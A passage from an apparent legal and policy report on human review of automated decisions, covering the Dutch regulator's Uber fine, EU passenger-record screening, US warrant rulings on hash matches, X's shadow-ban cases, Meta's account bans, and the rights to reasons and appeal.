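|---|---|---|
| Suspected fraud | The AP found that software acted alone | The AP's findings do not cover this; Uber says that a person reviewed each case |
| Low customer ratings | The AP found that software acted alone | The AP found that software acted alone when ratings stayed low; Uber denies this |

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, says in its summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, that the violations have stopped.

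The fine is the second largest so far under the GDPR. It equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The AP had fined Uber three times before: €600,000 in 2018, €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data to the United States.

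Uber has appealed, and no court has yet made a final decision. The company says it never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding on ratings. Uber's records could settle much of this dispute if they show who closed each account and what that person looked at before doing so.

Uber does not make the same denial about temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, but says they were usually brief and that drivers could dispute them. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, stressed that drivers lost their income through Uber "from one moment to the next". Since Article 22 covers only decisions with serious effects, the outcome may depend on how long the suspensions lasted.

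Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out the drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published its own count, so it is hard to judge how many drivers lost income.

IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that Uber also argues it ended these practices years ago and that its current policies include human review. That might help reduce the fine, but it would not make the earlier decisions lawful. Fines of this size often change on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then had been annulled by courts or were still being challenged by companies.

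### Suspending first and reviewing later

The court's and the regulator's findings are compatible because they concern different decisions. The court examined permanent deactivations for fraud, which Uber said people had reviewed, but Uber could not show that the review mattered. The regulator, the AP, examined temporary suspensions and found that no human was involved. Uber could therefore be telling the truth that people reviewed every permanent deactivation for fraud and still have broken the law each time its software suspended someone.

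A firm that suspends first and reviews later makes two decisions. Suppose software suspends a driver at 6 p.m. on Friday, and at 10 a.m. on Monday a reviewer reads the trip records, calls the driver and restores the account. The review is real, and a record of it would be the kind of evidence that the appeal court found missing. But no person took part in Friday's decision, and the driver has lost 64 hours of access and a weekend's income.

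Verdier thinks a person should have looked at such decisions first. A ride platform could have reviewers on duty on Friday night. If it can't afford them, it could take a milder measure until Monday, such as holding the fare from the suspicious trip. Even this could be a significant decision. In a related case in March 2021, the district court held that Ola, another ride company, had significantly affected drivers when its software automatically deducted money for rides it classified as invalid.

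A firm that meets the conditions of the contract exception may let software suspend accounts on its own, although the Platform Work Directive rules this out for people who work through apps. PPC Land suggests that the AP would have analysed the case differently if the European Commission's proposed change to Article 22 had already been law. The change would have made it easier for Uber to use the contract exception, but it would not obviously have helped with the AP's separate finding that Uber had told drivers too little.

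The cheapest response to the fine would be to have an employee click "suspend" on every flag. The firm would then have to show, as Uber had to in 2023, that the employee's part in the decision was more than symbolic.

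## Human review as a condition of state action on a machine match

Under Article 22, a company can sometimes let software decide alone, but the European authorities that screen air passengers for terrorists and serious criminals must have an official check every match before the police receive it. In the United States, if an online service's software flags a user's file and nobody at the company has opened it, police in some parts of the country need a warrant to open it.

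### How software screens air passengers

Airlines keep a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, which includes the traveller's name, itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage. The EU's PNR Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send these records to a national authority, called a passenger information unit, for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world. Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian group separate from the French one behind the Uber complaint, challenged Belgium's version of the law. In June 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains*, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

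The screening has two stages. First, software compares each record with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns the unit has chosen in advance. A positive result is a "hit", which an official then reviews "by non-automated means" to decide whether the police or another authority may need to act. The unit may forward a hit only after this review.

The Court limited what the software may look for. The unit may use only databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert, such as stolen passports, and may not search the wider files of intelligence agencies. The criteria must single out people whom the authorities could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, and they must not disadvantage people, even indirectly, because of their ethnicity, religion or other protected characteristics.

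The criteria must also take account of facts that suggest innocence. For example, a pattern that flags last-minute bookings on roundabout routes might have to allow for signs of an ordinary business trip. Units must regularly update their criteria based on what they learn from false positives.

### Why a person must check every hit

The requirement comes from two earlier rulings. Opinion 1/15 (2017) concerned a planned agreement to send passenger data to Canada. The Court held that automated analysis of unverified data always has some margin of error, and that a person must re-examine any positive result before the authorities act against a passenger. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) concerned a French law under which telecoms companies had to scan their customers' traffic and location data for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this only while a country faced a genuine and serious threat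 to national security that was present or foreseeable. It again required a person to re-examine each positive result before the state acted on it.

In 2022, the CJEU cited a European Commission document showing that individual review in 2018 and 2019 had found at least five in six of the people identified by the software to be incorrect matches. This is to be expected, since few air passengers are terrorists or serious criminals. The Court still considered the system suitable for fighting crime because it had identified some passengers who presented a risk. But it said that this suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

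Critics thought the Court expected too much from the reviewers. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights*, written before the judgment, argued that the link between air travel and serious crime was too weak to justify treating every passenger as a potential suspect. Human review doesn't address that objection, because it begins after the software has searched everyone's records. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022) called the outcome regrettable.

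The five-in-six figure is also an override rate of at least 83%, which is strong evidence that the reviewers were not simply approving hits, but it does not show how accurate they were. Suppose the software flags 600 people and reviewers clear 500 of them. If 50 of the remaining 100 are also innocent, the software was wrong about 550 people, but the official figure would still be five in six. The figure also does not show how many dangerous passengers the software missed or the reviewers wrongly cleared.

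### What the reviewer must do

A reviewer at a passenger information unit has real power to stop a case. In Baum and Laux's terms, the reviewer is a gate, because the unit cannot pass on a hit without the review. The CJEU set out several requirements for how the review must work:

- The unit must have clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.
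- Reviewers must also check whether the software's results are discriminatory.
- They must not pass on a hit if the review produces no reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
- The unit must document the processing, including the individual review, so that others can check whether it was lawful.
- The unit needs enough staff and equipment to do all this.

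The police also have a duty not to rely on the automated result alone when making a decision that seriously affects someone. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the reviewer's conclusion should prevail.

These rules are more specific than Article 22, which doesn't say how a human should reach a decision. They also address the problem Uber had in Amsterdam, where it could describe its procedure but not prove what its employees had done. A passenger information unit has to create that evidence as it works. But reviewers can come to treat objective criteria as a checklist and complete it without thinking.

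### Self-learning systems and access to the grounds

The Court held that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. It also warned that it might be impossible to tell why such a system had flagged someone. A reviewer would then have no reasoning to check, and the passenger would struggle to show in court that the result was discriminatory. EDRi notes that the Advocate General, who advised the Court in the case, had already said that human review is effective only if people can understand the reason for a match.

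It is less clear whether the ban covers a machine-learning model that engineers train once, test and then leave unchanged. Such a model does not modify its own criteria, so the Court's wording seems to leave some room for it. But the argument about opacity applies just as strongly, because reviewers who see only a score of 0.87 cannot tell how the model reached it, whether or not the model later changes.

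The Court also required the authorities to ensure that the affected person understands the criteria and programs well enough to decide whether to go to court. They need not reveal the criteria at this stage. If the person sues, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the programs applied them. The person must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk. Uber had to disclose less to its drivers, because the Dutch court let it withhold some information to protect its trade secrets.

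A passenger who never learns about a match can't use any of these rights. According to Verfassungsblog (2023) and the legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the judgment seems to require notifying the passenger after a positive match. Verfassungsblog reports that neither the directive nor most national laws expressly provided for this in 2023.

The error figures for 2018 and 2019 predate the judgment, so they can't show whether the new requirements improved the review. The units could help by publishing from their records how many hits the software produced, how many the reviewers cleared, and what happened to the people whose names they passed on.

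### Matched files and the American warrant rule

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private belongings. It restricts the government but not private companies. Under the "private search" doctrine, police may repeat a search a private party already made, as long as they do not go beyond it.

Two Supreme Court cases show how far the government can go without a warrant after a private search. In *Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could examine the package without a warrant because it was virtually certain that they would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter* (1980), people who received a package of films by mistake read the explicit labels but did not watch the films, so the government needed a warrant to watch them.

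Courts now have to decide whether a computer match is more like opening a package or reading its label. Google looks for known images of child sexual abuse by using hashes, short strings of characters that software calculates from a file to identify it. A trained employee or contractor first views an image and classifies it as illegal, and Google stores its hash. Software then compares that hash with the hashes of files other users upload.

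US law does not require companies to search for child sexual abuse images, but they must report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards the reports to police. Google sometimes has a person open a matched file before reporting it, but often does not.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments, but neither Google nor the national centre had opened them. An agent opened all four without a warrant, then used detailed descriptions of them to obtain warrants for Luke Wilson's email account and home. The Ninth Circuit held that the agent had learned important new information from the images and had viewed files that no one else had, and it vacated Wilson's conviction. A California state court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same four images a year earlier.

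In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit reasoned similarly. From Google's match, police knew only that Ryan Maher's file had the same hash as an image that someone at Google had once classified as illegal. An investigator then opened the file and learned what the image showed. The court accepted that the match might well have justified a warrant, but held that it could not replace one. It also held that a Google employee's viewing of another user's copy did not reduce Maher's privacy in his own file, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal.

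These courts ask whether anyone had already reviewed the particular file that police opened. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), Google's software had matched 156 files in one account and its staff had opened 31 of them. A detective then opened at least three of the other 125 without a warrant. The court held this unlawful, so the staff's review of 31 files did not cover the rest.

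### The case for treating a match as a search

Three federal appeals courts take the opposite view: the Fifth Circuit in *Reddick* (2018), the Sixth in *Miller* (2020) and the Eleventh in *United States v. Brillhart*, decided on 9 July 2026. *Brillhart* gives the fullest defence of that position. Google had reported four of Richard Brillhart's files, three after human review and one because of a hash match alone. The court held that police could open the file reported on the hash match alone without a warrant, because the software had only repeated an earlier human judgement about the same image.

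The court rejected the comparison with the film labels in *Walter*. Anyone can put a misleading label on a box, but software calculates a hash from the file's own data, so changing the image changes the hash. The judges also thought that the scope of a private search depends on which files the company examined, not how closely it examined them. On personal rights, they reasoned that the match links the earlier judgement to the suspect by showing that the same file is in the suspect's account.

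A hash match is convincing evidence that two files are the same. The Eleventh Circuit cites an estimate that two different files have about a one in nine quintillion chance of sharing a hash. But the court goes too far when it says that the hash "is the content". As the Second Circuit points out, nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash, so an officer who has only the hash doesn't know what the picture shows.

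The odds also don't measure whether the person who classified the original image was right. If a Google employee mistook an innocent family photograph for abuse, the software would still accurately match every copy of it. The Fourth Circuit had no evidence of how accurate Google's reviewers were. Google apparently does not keep the original images, so the only way to check an old classification may be to look at a new copy.

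The courts may disagree partly because prosecutors presented different evidence of reliability. Witnesses in Brillhart's case testified that hashes were reliable and nobody contradicted them, whereas the Fourth Circuit had no evidence on how often Google's algorithm made mistakes. Better evidence would probably not end the split, though, because the courts that require a warrant also rely on the privacy of the unopened file.

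### Inexact matches and the consequences of an unlawful search

The case for treating a match as a private search is weaker when the software also accepts files that are only similar. In *United States v. Johnson* (D.C. Circuit, 31 July 2026), Google had used a tool that flags a video if any part of it matches known material, including slightly altered versions. A flagged video could therefore contain private footage that no Google employee had ever seen. The court knew of no ruling that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and left the question open.

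The D.C. Circuit said that all the earlier cases had involved exact matches, but the distinction is less clear than that. The Ninth Circuit found that the government had not proved that Wilson's images were exact duplicates, and Google stated in the Maher and Lowers cases that its technology finds "exact or very similar" images. The D.C. Circuit also counted two appeals courts against a warrant requirement and three in favour, but it omitted *Brillhart*, which makes the split three to three.

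Even where police needed a warrant, they could often still use what they found. In all five cases below, police opened at least one file that no employee of the company had viewed.

| Court and case | Did police need a warrant? | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, *Wilson* | Yes | No |
| Second Circuit, *Maher* | Yes | Yes, because police had reason to believe at the time that they needed no warrant |
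| Fourth Circuit, *Lowers* | Yes | Yes, because the search had too weak a link to the evidence found months later |
| Eleventh Circuit, *Brillhart* | No | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit, *Johnson* | The court did not decide | Yes, because police later relied in good faith on a magistrate judge's advice |

In Stephen Johnson's case, a detective had opened three or four of about 220 files before a prosecutor raised doubts. The detective then applied for a warrant, but the magistrate judge refused, saying none was necessary. The detective opened the rest, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. The good faith argument should become harder to make in regions where an appeals court has now required a warrant. An agent in Wilson's case testified that the San Diego task force already gets a warrant before opening files the company has not viewed.

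The Supreme Court could settle the disagreement. In June 2026 the privacy group PPSA (2026) urged it to hear a case about a Snapchat video that police had viewed without a warrant after a hash match. Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026) reports that Wisconsin opposed review, partly because its prosecution could continue without the disputed evidence.

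### Two different uses of human review

European and American courts want a person involved for different reasons. In Europe, the reviewer's main job is to find mistakes, because most passenger hits are wrong. Hash matches are usually right, and the American courts that require a warrant are mainly protecting the privacy of a file that nobody has opened.

Human review also affects the passenger and the Google user differently. A passenger is safer when an official reviews the hit, because the official can end the case. A Google user loses protection when an employee opens the file and confirms the match, because police can then view the file without a warrant. But the employee can also help a user whose file the software matched by mistake, by stopping the report before it reaches the police.

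Companies could do more of this checking. Google submitted 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 9,100 hours, a year's work for roughly five full-time employees. The real workload would be larger because one report can contain many files. Looking at this material all day is also hard on the people who do it. But the volume alone does not make human review impractical for a company of Google's size.

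A warrant is a weaker check on the match itself. The judge decides whether the police have good enough grounds for a search, usually from a written statement and without seeing the file. If an employee misclassified the original image years ago, the judge cannot know, because the mistake is discovered only when someone opens the file.

Both systems need a reliable record of whether and how a person reviewed a match. In Maher's case, Google answered "No" to a question on the national centre's form about whether it had viewed the "entire contents" of the file. Where courts require a warrant for files the company has not viewed, that answer can determine whether police need one. But a "Yes" would not show how carefully the employee had looked or why they thought the image was illegal. A passenger information unit has to document its review well enough for a supervisor or court to check whether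 the review was lawful.

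## Notice, reasons and appeal

Learning about an automated decision is only the first step in challenging it, whether the person affected is an air passenger, a bank customer or a social media user. People need five things to contest one, and formal review can deprive them of each.

| What the person needs | Why it matters | What can happen when review is only formal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | Without it, a block can look like a technical fault | The reviewer clicks "confirm" and nobody has the job of telling the person |
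| Notice that software made it | The person knows which legal rights to claim | The company says that its team reviewed the case |
| The reasons | The person can answer them | The reviewer recorded none, so the company has only a score and a threshold |
| The data used | The person can correct mistakes | Nobody opened the records, so nobody noticed that they belong to another customer |
| A route to someone who can reverse the decision | A good answer can restore the account | The appeal goes back to the same software, or to a person who sees only its score |

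Missing reasons are harder to fix later than a missing notice or appeal, because a company can send a notice late but cannot disclose reasons that its human reviewer never had.

### A restriction that nobody announced

Danny Mekić is a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam. On 11 October 2023 he posted a link on X, formerly Twitter, to a news article about criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse. The post included the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software treated the post as possible child exploitation and restricted his whole account, so his posts no longer appeared in search results or in the timelines of people who did not follow him. This is often called a shadow ban, because the user can keep posting and may not notice the restriction.

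X did not tell Mekić about the restriction, and he learned of it from other users two days later. When he asked the company for help, he received an automatic reply saying that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases". On 16 October X looked at the post again, decided that the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, also without telling him. In November it referred him to its privacy policy. It identified the post that had caused the restriction only in January 2024, after he had gone to court.

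X's second review changed the outcome within five days, but Mekić could not take part in it, for example by pointing out that he had linked to a news report.

Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, ruled on his GDPR claim on 4 July. X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had set the detection system's parameters. The court rejected this because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict his account. Human involvement began only when someone with the authority to change the restriction assessed it and considered all the relevant data. On X's argument, hardly any decision would count as automated, because people choose the rules or thresholds of almost every system.

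The court also considered the effect serious enough for Article 22 to apply, even though the restriction was short and left the account open. Mekić used the account for his work, and a suspected link to child abuse could have led to a report to the American national centre that collects such reports. There was not enough evidence that X had made one.

When X restricted Mekić's account, it should therefore have told him and explained what would happen next, so that he could object. The court did not blame X for restricting the account while it investigated. Software can restrict an account within seconds and still comply with this ruling, because it can notify the user just as quickly.

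### What an explanation must contain

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because software at Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, which suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more.

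The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so a general account of how such systems work is not enough. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show the person which of their data the software used. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

It also cannot just hand over the algorithm or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

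An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted much more, including the formula, the value given to each fact about the customer, and a list of scores from a full year so that the customer could check her own. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. Its approach makes explanations more useful to most people but harder to verify, and the customer in this case had good reason to doubt what the company told her. She can separately demand the credit profile and check the data in it. If the Austrian court finds that the profile the company used differed from the result it gave her, the company must also explain why.

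Suppose software locks someone's email account. Neither "Your risk score was 0.87" nor "we detected unusual activity" would meet this standard. A much better explanation would be that someone signed in from a new phone in Lyon and changed the recovery address two minutes later, and that the software would not have locked the account if the phone had been familiar. The account holder could reply that they had bought a phone and gone on holiday, or that they had never been to Lyon.

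A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests case by case.

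### Decisions in which a person took part

This right to an explanation applies only to decisions that are solely automated, which is why the Uber driver whom the company had interviewed did not get information about its software. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills that gap. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If software flags an employee as an insider threat and a manager then dismisses them, the employee could use this right even if the manager had studied the whole file.

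This right will not help with most security decisions, however, because it applies only to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and most security tools fall outside them. Critical infrastructure is on the list but is also excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

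Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation but not a right to appeal. Because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, the right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

### Reasons and complaints on online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, gives social media users stronger rights. Under Article 17, a service that hosts users' content must give reasons when it restricts a post or an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The user must learn:

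- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts
- which facts the service relied on
- whether software found the content or helped make the decision
- which law or rule the content broke, and why
- how to challenge the decision.

This duty applies whether or not a person took part in the decision, so a platform cannot avoid it by adding a reviewer. Article 20 of the DSA also requires online platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The DSA lets software ban someone on its own, but qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and a platform may not decide them solely by automated means.

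Article 20 could still allow review that is only a formality. A platform might have one employee approve thousands of replies to complaints drafted by a model, then argue that it had not decided the complaints "solely" by automated means. The Amsterdam court's test for human involvement under the GDPR would prevent this, but it is unclear whether courts will apply it to Article 20.

These rights do not help a customer whose bank blocks a payment. They also may not help someone whose social media account is locked after a suspicious sign-in, because Article 17 concerns content that users provide.

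Mekić relied on the DSA in a second case, a small claim he brought without a lawyer. In Court of Amsterdam (2024), dated 5 July, the judge found that X's messages to him did not meet the requirements of Article 17. The automatic reply did not tell him there was a restriction, and the January 2024 letter did not explain how to challenge it. X pointed to the size of its platform, but the judge noted that the DSA requires more of large platforms.

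Even so, the judge refused to declare formally that X had breached Article 17, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the delay. This weakens the duty to give reasons, since a company can withhold them until someone sues and then make the claim pointless by supplying them.

The court's only formal declaration was that X had broken its contract with Mekić, which summaries of the case sometimes miss. Golunova (2024), in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, reports that the court declared breaches of Articles 12 and 17. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, describes the outcome as the first award of damages under the DSA, but the judge based the award of $1.87, part of Mekić's subscription fee, on the contract.

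The order under Article 12 of the DSA may matter more in practice. That article requires a point of contact that does not rely only on automated tools. The judge gave X two weeks to provide Mekić with one and set a penalty of €100 for each day of delay, up to €100,000.

### Meta's account bans

Facebook and Instagram users have complained of similar problems with Meta, which owns both. The Oversight Board, a panel that Meta funds to review some of its content decisions, received more than 750 public comments for *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The decision, published on 4 June, was the Board's first on a permanent account ban.

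Many commenters said they did not understand why Meta had banned them. Some said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation, and others said strangers had taken over their accounts. Many believed no human had been involved, even in their appeals, and some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments.

These people chose to comment, so we cannot estimate from their comments how often Meta is wrong, and some of them may well have broken its rules. But they are well placed to say whether Meta gave them a reason they could understand, and even someone who broke a rule needs to know which one.

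WMAR-2 News' *Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?* describes two women whom Meta accused of violations involving children. One, a student who sometimes works at a preschool, said Meta would not explain the accusation "due to privacy and security reasons". Both got their accounts back after the television station contacted Meta. Evidently someone at the company could reverse the bans, but the ordinary appeal had not reached that person.

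In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users could often appeal a wrongful ban only to more AI. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC about a Toronto woman who lost her accounts in September. Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". It closed her appeal within minutes and told her she could not appeal again. She could not reach a human, only chatbots that could not solve the problem.

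The Board's own case was different. Meta had chosen it, and the Board agreed with the ban because the account had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on those threats only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Personal contacts or press attention seem to have helped both victims of abuse and people who said Meta had banned them by mistake.

The Board still had serious concerns about how Meta bans people. Meta spread its rules over several pages that contradicted each other. One page set a 30-day restriction after five violations, and another set it after ten. Instagram had no temporary suspensions for breaking its rules, so a user's next penalty after losing access to live video could be losing the account.

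According to the Board, platforms should tell users which rule they broke, what the penalty is, what part automation played and how to appeal. Users should keep access to this information after a ban and be able to give written reasons for their appeal. The Board also said appeals are not effective if they "run the same decision through the same automated process". The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, although WMAR-2 News calls these principles recommendations.

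The Board wanted platforms to prioritise human review in "edge cases", particularly where a single violation leads to a ban. It did not ask for a human to decide every appeal. Prioritising edge cases could miss the mistakes the software makes with the highest confidence, unless a user's written explanation is also enough to send a case to a person.

### Average error rates and individual appeals

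People need a way to contest mistaken automated bans, even if the platform is right to argue that its AI makes fewer mistakes than human moderators and is therefore a real improvement.

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 bans by moderators are wrong, compared with 20 of every 1,000 by AI. The 20 people wrongly banned by AI don't benefit from its lower error rate. If they appeal to the same model with the same evidence, it will probably uphold all 20 bans. A moderator who makes more mistakes overall could still correct some of these, because people and software tend to make different mistakes. The moderator could also consider new evidence, such as proof that a hacker had posted the illegal images that led to a ban.

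Human review of appeals can also reinstate people who broke the rules. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the AI's verdicts rejected 46% of its false positives, but also 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts. Suppose the 20 wrongly banned people appeal, along with 100 people who did break the rules. If reviewers were as accurate as those analysts, they would restore about nine of the wrongly banned accounts and 12 of the rule-breakers' accounts. Judging bans is different from judging emails, but platforms have some reason to worry about letting offenders back. Asking users for new evidence should help reviewers tell the two groups apart.

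An average can also hide errors that keep affecting the same people. Mekić triggered X's software by writing about a policy on child abuse. Journalists, researchers and survivors who write about the subject might trigger it repeatedly, even if the system is very accurate for everyone else.

Outsiders would also need better figures to check a platform's claim about its error rate. The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules. The figures it lists do not include the number of bans reversed on appeal, which would give some indication of how often bans are wrong.

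### When reasons help attackers

Security teams have a good argument against giving full reasons. If a bank tells a fraudster that it blocks transfers above €900 to new payees, the fraudster will send €890. The risk is greatest when one attacker controls many accounts and can compare the explanations.

X made a similar argument when it appealed against the GDPR ruling. The district court had ordered it to disclose, among other things, Mekić's entries in Guano, X's internal log of its actions on each account. In an unpaid expert opinion for the appeal, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) considered the danger small. Guano records results, such as the kind of alert and the measure taken, but not how the software detected the problem. Working that out would often take a very large number of cases, and the data can be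 outdated within months because detection methods keep changing.

They also point out that attackers can already test many systems by checking whether their own posts disappear. Article 17 of the DSA entitles users to much of the same information anyway, with narrow exceptions, such as one for deceptive mass advertising.

Some of their evidence also supports X's position. Between October 2024 and March 2025, X took about 4.5 million moderation measures in the Netherlands under its own terms and only 1,506 on legal grounds. Irion and colleagues conclude that X can rarely justify secrecy as a way to prevent crime. But about 97% of the measures under its terms were against spam and platform manipulation, where organised attackers are most likely to study the system. A spammer given a detailed reason might learn what triggered the filter. Irion and colleagues accept that they could not rule out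 every risk without seeing the data.

### Giving reasons without revealing the system

One solution is the kind of partial disclosure that the appeal court expected from Uber. The bank could say that it stopped a transfer because the payee was new and the amount was unusual for the customer, without giving the limit. The Court of Justice also suggested explaining what would have changed the result, but this needs some care because attackers want to know that too. A security team could choose a change that only the real customer can make. For example, it could say that it would not have locked the account if the user had entered the code sent to their registered phone. An intruder without the phone gains little from this.

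An organisation can also delay some of the details. A bank investigating a group of linked accounts could immediately tell each customer that it had blocked their account and how to object, but wait until the investigation ended to explain how it had found the links. By then the information may be less useful to attackers.

The notice should be sent immediately, because a customer who needs to pay rent today has to object today. The GDPR also limits how long organisations can take to answer a request for personal data, normally to one month, with up to two more for complex requests. In money laundering cases, however, the law can forbid a bank from telling customers that it has reported them.

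If the two sides still disagree, a judge can look at the secret material. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did this in Mekić's case on 14 April 2026. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full Guano notes and considered X's objections to disclosing each part.

| What X wanted to withhold | May X withhold it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for content unsuitable for work | No | X could not show how giving them to this user would help anyone evade its systems |
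| Advertising labels | No | They showed a level of reliability but not how the system worked |
| Spam filter labels | No | There were only a few, some were outdated, and X had not shown a concrete risk |
| Account security data | No | It added little to what the user already knew |
| Exact times of automated actions | Yes, but it must give the day | They could show operators of bots how quickly X's systems respond |
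| Employees' names | Yes | They were other people's personal data, and the user did not want them |

X was able to withhold the timestamps because it could explain who might misuse them and how. A general warning about evasion was not enough to withhold the rest. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026), a reply to the Dutch parliament, the state secretary for justice took the ruling to mean that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances, and did not regard this as a new interpretation of the GDPR.

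Judicial review of secret material protects both sides, but it is slow. The restriction on Mekić's account lasted five days, and the appeal ruling came two and a half years after he first asked for his data. Until then he had received only about 10% of it, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026). Few people would pursue a case for that long. A person also cannot respond to evidence that only the judge has seen, so the judge has to think of the questions that person would have asked.

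Companies could avoid some of these disputes by deciding in advance what they can disclose. ICTRecht advises them to record a concrete risk for every item they withhold. A security team could do this when it writes a detection rule, and prepare an explanation that is safe to send with the first notice. The person writing the rule probably knows better than a lawyer would months later which details would help an attacker.

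## Proof and responsibility in court

When someone challenges a security decision in court, the judge can examine the rule or model that flagged them, the data it used, the logs, and the reviewer's reasons. Suppose a bank closes a customer's account for fraud and the customer sues. The rule flags anyone who receives five or more payments from strangers in a day, and the data show that this customer received six. The logs show that an analyst had the payment records open for four minutes. Only the analyst can explain why the payments looked like fraud rather than ticket money for a school raffle.

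All of this evidence weakens with time. If the bank has since retrained the model or narrowed the rule, the judge needs the version that was running that day. If the bank has corrected the data, the current record may no longer show the mistake. Memory is even less reliable. The analysts studied by Moosmann and colleagues often could not explain even correct verdicts they had just reached, and a trial may come years later.

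### A witness who can only repeat the score

An analyst who just clicked "confirm" can testify only that the system flagged the customer. The judge must then either trust the system or reopen the case and do the analyst's job, which means going through the payments, hearing the customer and deciding afresh whether there was fraud. The customer might settle the question with a photograph of the raffle poster, but the judge can reopen the case only if the bank kept the records.

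A party in a civil case must usually prove that a claim is more likely than not to be true. A flag alone falls far short of that standard in the account example, where intruders control only 95 of the 1,094 flagged accounts, or about 9%. A reviewer's confirmation adds to the proof only if the reviewer is more likely to confirm a correct flag than a false one. The accuracy figures from the earlier comparison of reviewers show how much it could add.

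| Reviewer | Intruders confirmed (of 95) | Harmless people confirmed (of 999) | Chance that a confirmed flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks "confirm" every time | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| As accurate as Bono's aware group | 84 | 539 | 13% |
| As accurate as Moosmann and colleagues' analysts | 75 | 104 | 42% |
| As accurate as Aljumaily and colleagues assume | 86 | 50 | 63% |

These are averages from different tasks, and a judge must decide one person's case on its own facts. Still, "our specialist team confirmed it" proves very little until the organisation shows what the team looked at or how often it clears people. If the software's flags were right 99 times in 100, a flag would be strong evidence even without a reviewer, but the organisation would have to prove that figure.

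### How European judges treat the human's part

Biber's chapter *Between Humans and Machines* (2024) examines four disputes from the Netherlands, Italy and Germany. In all four, the judges struggled to describe how the algorithm worked. They concentrated on what the system was for and how the organisation used it.

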